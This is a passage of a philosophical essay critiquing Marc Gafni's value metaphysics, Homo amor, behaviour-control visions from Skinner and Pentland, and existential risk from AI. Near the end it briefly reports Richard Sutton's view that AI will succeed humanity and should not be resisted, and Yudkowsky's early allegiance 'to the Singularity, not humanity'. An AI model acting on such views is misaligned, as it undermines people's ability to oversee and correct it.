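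In a more detailed argument to Segall, Gafni said that every existential risk is a global problem that requires global coordination. Coordination, he argued, requires resonance, which requires coherence, which requires intimacy, which requires a shared story of value. The step from coherence to intimacy adds little, because Gafni calls them "almost the same word" in the *Conversations* episode. His main claim is that people cannot coordinate without a shared story of value. The evidence he offered Segall is that he begins his work with couples by asking about their shared values.

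States can manage with much less shared value than couples can. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although they disagreed about property, religion and freedom. Neither wanted more fallout. Stein mentioned a similar motive when he told Segall that most of humanity would prefer not to have everything die. Gafni could call that preference a shared value, but then a very minimal one is enough for states to cooperate, and nobody has to accept a cosmic love story first.

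The foreword to the *Manifesto* goes further and claims that only new stories of value, combined with new technologies, have ever changed the course of history. The Black Death is an obvious counterexample. A weaker claim, that worldview is one cause among several, is plausible, since moral ideas helped to end the slave trade.

Temple could not exempt this theory from such evidence. Pollock quotes with approval Temple's description of the basic truths as premises, "not conclusions of philosophical argument subject to refutation". That may be reasonable for metaphysical axioms, but a theory about what makes institutions change is a claim about history that historians can check.

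The theory also shapes what Gafni asks of technologists. In *World Religion as a Context for Our Diversity*, Gafni (2024) says that bringing the creators of AI into the field of value is an overriding moral imperative. Doing so might change what some of them want to build, though a firm that fears its competitors may build the same thing anyway.

### Does Homo amor end human sovereignty?

In *Transhumanist Visions*, Courtenay Turner (2025) regards Homo amor as a form of transhumanism. She compares it with the vision of Nick Land, a philosopher who expects capitalism and machine intelligence to make humans obsolete. She argues that Land's mechanical path and Temple's erotic one both subordinate individuals to a larger system and end human sovereignty. She also accuses Temple's movement of using stories and institutions to manufacture consent, and of a spiritual version of eugenics.

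Homo amor depends on a change of worldview, so "transhumanism" is the wrong word for it if the word means using technology to surpass human limits. Turner has some reason to use the word more broadly. Gafni and Hubbard, in *Conscious Evolution*, present Homo amor as "humanity's next evolutionary stage". Philosophy for Life's *Barbara Marx Hubbard and the Evolutionary Leaders* describes a group, pictured with Hubbard among its members, that announced a leap from Homo sapiens to "a whole new species". The charge of eugenics is weaker, since the definition of Homo amor includes no plan to control who has children. People who believe they belong to the next stage may still look down on those who don't.

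Temple would answer the main charge by saying that intimacy means union without fusion. Temple describes totalitarianism as the terror of fusion and lists uniqueness, personhood and freedom among the first values. This is a clear answer, but Temple also calls otherness "never more than relative", because a deeper shared identity always lies beneath it. A person who feels no such identity may find the answer less reassuring.

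*A Threefold Cosmological Critique* asks how anyone can tell real intimacy from harmful fusion. Temple treats the cells of a body, which have given up much of their autonomy to form a greater whole, as an example of intimacy. People who lived like that would be abandoning themselves or submitting to coercion. A person can object or leave, which a cell mostly cannot do, but the formula has no term for consent. A stated right to refuse the story without losing one's vote, job or friends would answer Turner better than a definition that rules out fusion.

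Such a right matters more because Gafni and Hubbard call Homo amor the only response to the possible extinction of humanity. If that were true, anyone who declined to join would be endangering everyone else, and others would be tempted to overrule them.

### What a value sceptic could also decide

Segall is a much friendlier reader. He works in the tradition of Alfred North Whitehead, who thought some kind of feeling exists at every level of nature. Segall asked whether human beings are a product of evolution or the medium through which it expresses itself. Stein answered that value is probably more basic than consciousness. He also said that personhood goes back to the beginning in some sense, though he found this "a little weird" and said he and Gafni argue with Wilber about it.

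Segall had earlier invited his readers to live "as if" value were real. Gafni objected that value simply is real. Segall replied that he was trying to address a sceptical culture on its own terms, and suggested that living as if value were real might help make it real. His suggestion creates a difficulty for Gafni, because if people who only act as if value were real behave just like Homo amor, the metaphysics makes no difference to their conduct.

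Torfs and Valcke are nearly a test case. They write in the foreword that they built their companies on love and on letting people be themselves, while thinking of the companies' values as a useful social construct. Torfs's firm was voted Belgium's best place to work ten years in a row. They say studying with Gafni has greatly deepened their lives, and there is no reason to doubt them, but they were already running their businesses this way before he persuaded them that value is real.

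A sceptic who cares about democracy and peace could also agree with all of Gafni's answers on harder decisions. Segall asked him what blocks understanding between the Iranian and Israeli peoples, given the depth of both traditions. Gafni refused to treat their governments as moral equals, because Iran's funds groups that he calls death cults and Israel's is a pluralistic democracy. He also recommended that enemies study sacred texts together, and recalled proposing this to people connected with Hamas.

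In the *Conversations* episode, Gafni says that "life" and "choice" polarise people over abortion when each breaks away from the larger field of value, and that within the field the conflict becomes a paradox. Seeing it this way might make the two sides kinder to each other, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to decide whether to permit an abortion at twenty weeks.

A decision that only a realist about value could reach would most likely concern something nobody cares about. If value precedes life, as Temple believes, a lifeless planet may have some worth even if no creature ever sees it, and people would have a reason to leave it alone. Harari's test of suffering gives no such reason. But Temple also thinks the cosmos aims at greater complexity and intimacy, which is a reason to fill the planet with life. People would still have to choose between these two reasons.

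## Gafni's case against Silicon Valley's technological futures

Gafni and Stein planned *Exit the Silicon Maze* as their main attack on Silicon Valley, under the Temple name. Temple still listed the first volume, *Reconstructing Value & Preserving Human Freedom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, as forthcoming in January 2026, and it does not seem to have come out since. When Gafni and Stein appeared on The Jim Rutt Show in 2025, Rutt had eighteen pages of notes on the book. They discussed mostly metaphysics and never reached the notes, but Stein did outline the political argument.

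### From Skinner to social physics

Gafni's two main targets are B. F. Skinner and Alex Pentland. Skinner was an American psychologist who explained behaviour by its consequences. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking a disc will peck it more often, and on Skinner's account, explaining this doesn't require knowing what the pigeon thinks. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he applied this approach to society. He argued that people's surroundings already control what they do, so a culture should design those surroundings on purpose and give up the idea of an inner self that chooses freely.

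Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, has far richer data. In *Social Physics* (2014) he uses records from phones and wearable sensors to trace how habits and ideas spread among people who know one another. In one experiment he describes, paying someone's friends when that person exercised produced more exercise per dollar than paying the person directly.

Stein told Rutt that both men think the rules of physics and chemistry apply at every level up to societies. If they are right, someone with enough data could engineer a society as exactly as a chemist runs a reaction. Experts could then produce the right behaviour directly, so there would be little reason to let people argue and vote about how to live. Stein thinks plans are under way to "replace politics with the science of behavior control".

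Shoshana Zuboff had already connected Pentland with Skinner in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In extracts in *Behavioral Modification Theorists* (2019), she writes that Pentland revives Skinner's social vision and that both would let utopian planners impose their designs. Pentland might dispute this description, since he has campaigned for people to own and control the data that companies collect about them. Stein and Zuboff think his research leads to the end of politics, but he has not announced that as a goal.

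### What chaos rules out

Rutt thinks the programme would fail whether or not it is wicked. He calls the mistake "naive Newtonism" and cites deterministic chaos, in which a system obeys exact laws but tiny differences at the start grow until they make forecasts useless. Suppose an error doubles every day. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately then adds only ten days of useful prediction, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Rutt concludes that nobody can calculate the future of anything as complex as a society. He told his guests that they were also wrong to extend qualities of people down towards atoms.

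But a manipulator can nudge people, measure the result and adjust, without forecasting far ahead. During the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The researchers estimated that it led to about 340,000 extra votes. The message made no difference to most users, and nobody could have predicted which ones it would sway, but the total was large enough to tip a close election. So although chaos is a good argument against Skinner's planned society, it is a poor one against this kind of influence. Rutt also accused Pentland of treating people as isolated individuals, which is nearly the opposite of what Pentland does.

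Stein asked whether the mistake was only factual or also ethical. Rutt said it was certainly factual and probably ethical too. Stein has reason to want a firmer answer on the ethics, because the objection that something won't work gets weaker as the technology improves.

### Does the objection need real value?

Stein doubts that anyone can criticise behaviour control while holding that the universe is meaningless and everything in it is chance. Skinner's views lend this some support, since he defined good things as those that reinforce behaviour and judged cultures by whether they survive. He said there is no good reason to care whether one's culture survives, but that a culture is worse off if it hasn't persuaded its members that there is.

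Still, most people dislike being managed by others, and someone who thinks value begins with human beings can object on their behalf. But if a company conditioned a whole population to enjoy whatever it provided, a sceptic would have no complaint to take up, and by Harari's suffering test, nothing would be wrong. A realist can say that these people have lost something whether or not they miss it. Stein has a point here, but he needs only the premise that freedom is good even for people who have stopped wanting it. Many philosophers accept such premises without believing that value came before life.

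Gafni approached the question through an older dispute between C. S. Lewis and Skinner. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis, a Christian writer, warned that people who abandoned objective values, which he called the Tao, would fall under the power of a few "Conditioners". Skinner replied that the abolition of "autonomous man" was overdue. Gafni told Rutt that Lewis was wrong to think eternal value can't change, and that Skinner was wrong to think changing value can't be real. Gafni says value is eternal and also evolves. He is unfair to Lewis, who allowed for moral progress within the Tao. Lewis's example, which Temple could also use, was the step from not doing to others what you would hate to doing for them what you would like.

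In podcast episodes drawn from the book, Gafni and Stein derive a "right to attention" from their theory. They argue that clarified desire is value, that a clarified value is a right, and that attention is one of the first values of the universe, so a company that hijacks people's attention violates this right. The right is appealing, but the derivation is weak, because Temple also finds a kind of attention in electrons, for which nobody proposes rights. People must be entitled to protection because of something electrons lack, such as a life that constant distraction can spoil, and a sceptic about cosmic value can appeal to that too.

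### Techno-feudalism and the two deaths

Stein fears a system he calls techno-feudalism, in which large-scale behaviour control replaces political practice. The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis uses the word for an economic system. In his account, which The Philosophical Salon summarises, capitalism has given way to "cloud capital", whose owners collect rents and profit from the unpaid work of "cloud serfs". The label suits Stein less well, because medieval society had lords and serfs even though it took value to be thoroughly real.

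In *The Future of Humanity*, Gafni (2024) distinguishes two existential risks, the death of humanity and "the death of our humanity", which includes the loss of freedom. He says that AI may contribute to both. Similarly, an essay published by Fortune (2023) argued that AI is an existential danger in the philosophical sense, because it can alter how people see themselves and erode their abilities. The essay dismissed extinction as science fiction, partly because the AI of the time could not plan and pursue its own goals, an argument that looks weak now. Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* describes people who have lost all their choices to benevolent machines as perhaps "physically alive" but without dignity.

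Transhumanists have a version of this worry too. According to Public Seminar (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002 as a category for threats to humankind's potential to become posthuman. Bostrom's paper describes "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses the things people value. His category differs from Gafni's concern, however, because it would also count a humanity that stayed as it is for ever as a failure.

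Gafni's two risks need separate arguments. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views of extinction into three groups. Equivalence views locate all the harm in how people die out, further-loss views add the loss of what humanity would have become, and pro-extinctionist views count the result as good. Temple gives humanity a unique role in the cosmic story, so presumably holds a further-loss view. None of the three covers the death of our humanity, because in that case people survive. To explain what is lost, Gafni must say which human abilities matter, since losing the ability to refuse an order is much worse than losing the ability to read a map.

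In *Why the &#%! Is Value So Important?* (Temple, 2025), Gafni and Stein treat the decline as already under way. They argue that a predatory "anti-value" takes over where shared value disappears, and that rising suicide rates are one sign of this. The American rate did rise by about a third between 2000 and 2018, but according to the World Health Organization, the worldwide rate fell by about a third over nearly the same years. If suicide rates tracked the loss of shared value, that fall would suggest that the rest of the world was rediscovering intrinsic value, which seems unlikely.

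### The transhumanists' own theories of value

Gafni seems to say little about the creeds that *Homo Deus* describes. In the conversation with Rutt, neither he nor Stein mentions dataism, transhumanism, Ray Kurzweil or life extension. Any argument against these creeds attributed to him is therefore an inference.

Dataism is easier for Gafni to criticise than life extension. It values things by what they contribute to data processing, and Temple already calls it absurd to value a person only by what he contributes to society. In a conversation with Wilber that Temple released in May 2026, Gafni said that power is the value most prone to break away from all the others, and compared it to the ring in Tolkien's novels. By the same reasoning, a longer life would be good as part of a life shared with others, but bad if it became an obsession that crowded them out. Gafni could then criticise a billionaire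 who neglects his children in order to live longer, but he would have no obvious reason to oppose a drug that gave everyone twenty more healthy years.

Transhumanists also have a theory of value. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom says the core value is the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living, and he lists global security and wide access among the conditions for it. To explain how people could already value a life they cannot yet imagine, he uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis as an example. On this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible.

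Lewis's theory is very close to Temple's definition of value as clarified desire. Both start from what people want and correct it for ignorance and confusion. But on Lewis's theory two people could think clearly and still want different things, whereas Temple expects clarified desires to fit together because they all arise from one field. That is an advantage if Temple is right, though the disagreements among thoughtful people don't make that seem likely. Bostrom believes that someone who saw the matter clearly might well want to live for centuries. To refute him, Gafni would have to show where Bostrom's thinking is unclear, not just say that Bostrom's values have no cosmic foundation.

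Some early AI enthusiasts had, if anything, too grand a story of value. Torres, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), says that the race to build artificial general intelligence was at first about utopia rather than profit. According to Arc, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading voice warning that AI could wipe out humanity, declared in 1998 that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", meaning the point at which technology changes too fast for people to follow. He was not a nihilist, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover what was truly right and do it, as he explained in essays ten years later. He became alarmed once he gave up that expectation.

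### What Gafni asks of AI's makers

Gafni demands that the makers of AI, and the process of making it, enter "the field of value". Yudkowsky's history is a problem for this demand, because believing in real value made him less careful. Gafni's answer may lie in the title of his 2025 book, *Value Is a Feeling and Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Feel*. If people reach value only through feeling, intelligence alone will never lead a machine to it, and Gafni can explain why the young Yudkowsky was wrong. But Gafni also told Rutt that subatomic particles "obviously feel each other", so he has to explain why a proton feels something and a data centre doesn't. He might say that a data centre's parts feel but the whole doesn't, as followers of Whitehead say about stones. Even so, a device can protect what people value without feeling anything, as a smoke alarm does.

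In a published document called the Model Spec, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already asks its models to be honest, avoid causing harm and respect people's freedom to make their own choices. A reader can accept these principles without holding any view about the cosmos, and they include respect for the freedom that Stein fears Silicon Valley will destroy. Neither a published document nor a metaphysics would guarantee that the models behave well.

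Gafni could still press OpenAI on what it means to help someone. He might say that people often ask for things they wouldn't want on reflection, and that companies make money from this.

People in the industry disagree about the future, so Gafni has no single shared vision to condemn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has argued that AI will succeed humanity and that people should not resist it. The AI company Anthropic says it wants its models not to undermine human oversight.

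Even if everyone in the industry accepted value realism, that would not settle what they should build. RealClearWire's *The AI Challenge* (2025) compares two recent speeches. Pope Leo XIV asked a gathering of AI builders in Rome to consider "who we are becoming through the technologies we build", which is almost the same question Gafni asks. The chief executive of the data company Palantir appealed to America's founding commitment to basic rights and concluded that the country must remain the world's dominant technological culture. The founders regarded those rights as self-evident truths, so he can be as much a realist about value as the Pope.

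### Bentz on Homo Deus as utopia

Jan Bentz, of Blackfriars in Oxford, reaches some of Gafni's conclusions from a Christian starting point. In *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth* (2025), he argues that Harari dismisses the old religions as superstition and replaces them with a new one. Bentz calls Harari's future a myth because it tells people what they are and where they are going, and a utopia because it promises salvation within history and by human effort alone. He observes that no failure can count against this promise, because a utopian can always say that the perfect state has not arrived yet. Like Gafni, he invokes Lewis's Conditioners. Like Rutt, he also objects on practical grounds, saying Harari ignores that a computer in someone's brain could be hacked, run out of battery or crash with a "blue screen of death".

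Bentz often mistakes Harari's forecasts for recommendations. Harari wrote that the new projects "might be a big mistake" but that people will probably pursue them "even if it kills us". Bentz takes him to mean that the loss of life should deter nobody, though the sentence reads more naturally as a warning. Bentz also says that Harari considers hunger, sickness and death overcome, but Harari's list is famine, plague and war, and he treats immortality as a project people have yet to achieve.

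Bentz's analysis of utopias is more useful, and it applies to Gafni too. "Utopian" in Bentz's sense describes Homo amor better than Turner's label, "transhumanist". Gafni promises a new human and a "Planetary Awakening in Love", places both in the future, and expects people to bring them about. Bentz believes that fulfilment comes from a God beyond the world, so he would probably see this as another attempt to build heaven on earth. Gafni could answer that the field of value is already here and people only have to wake up to it. He would still need to say what would count as evidence that the awakening had failed, which he doesn't seem to have done.
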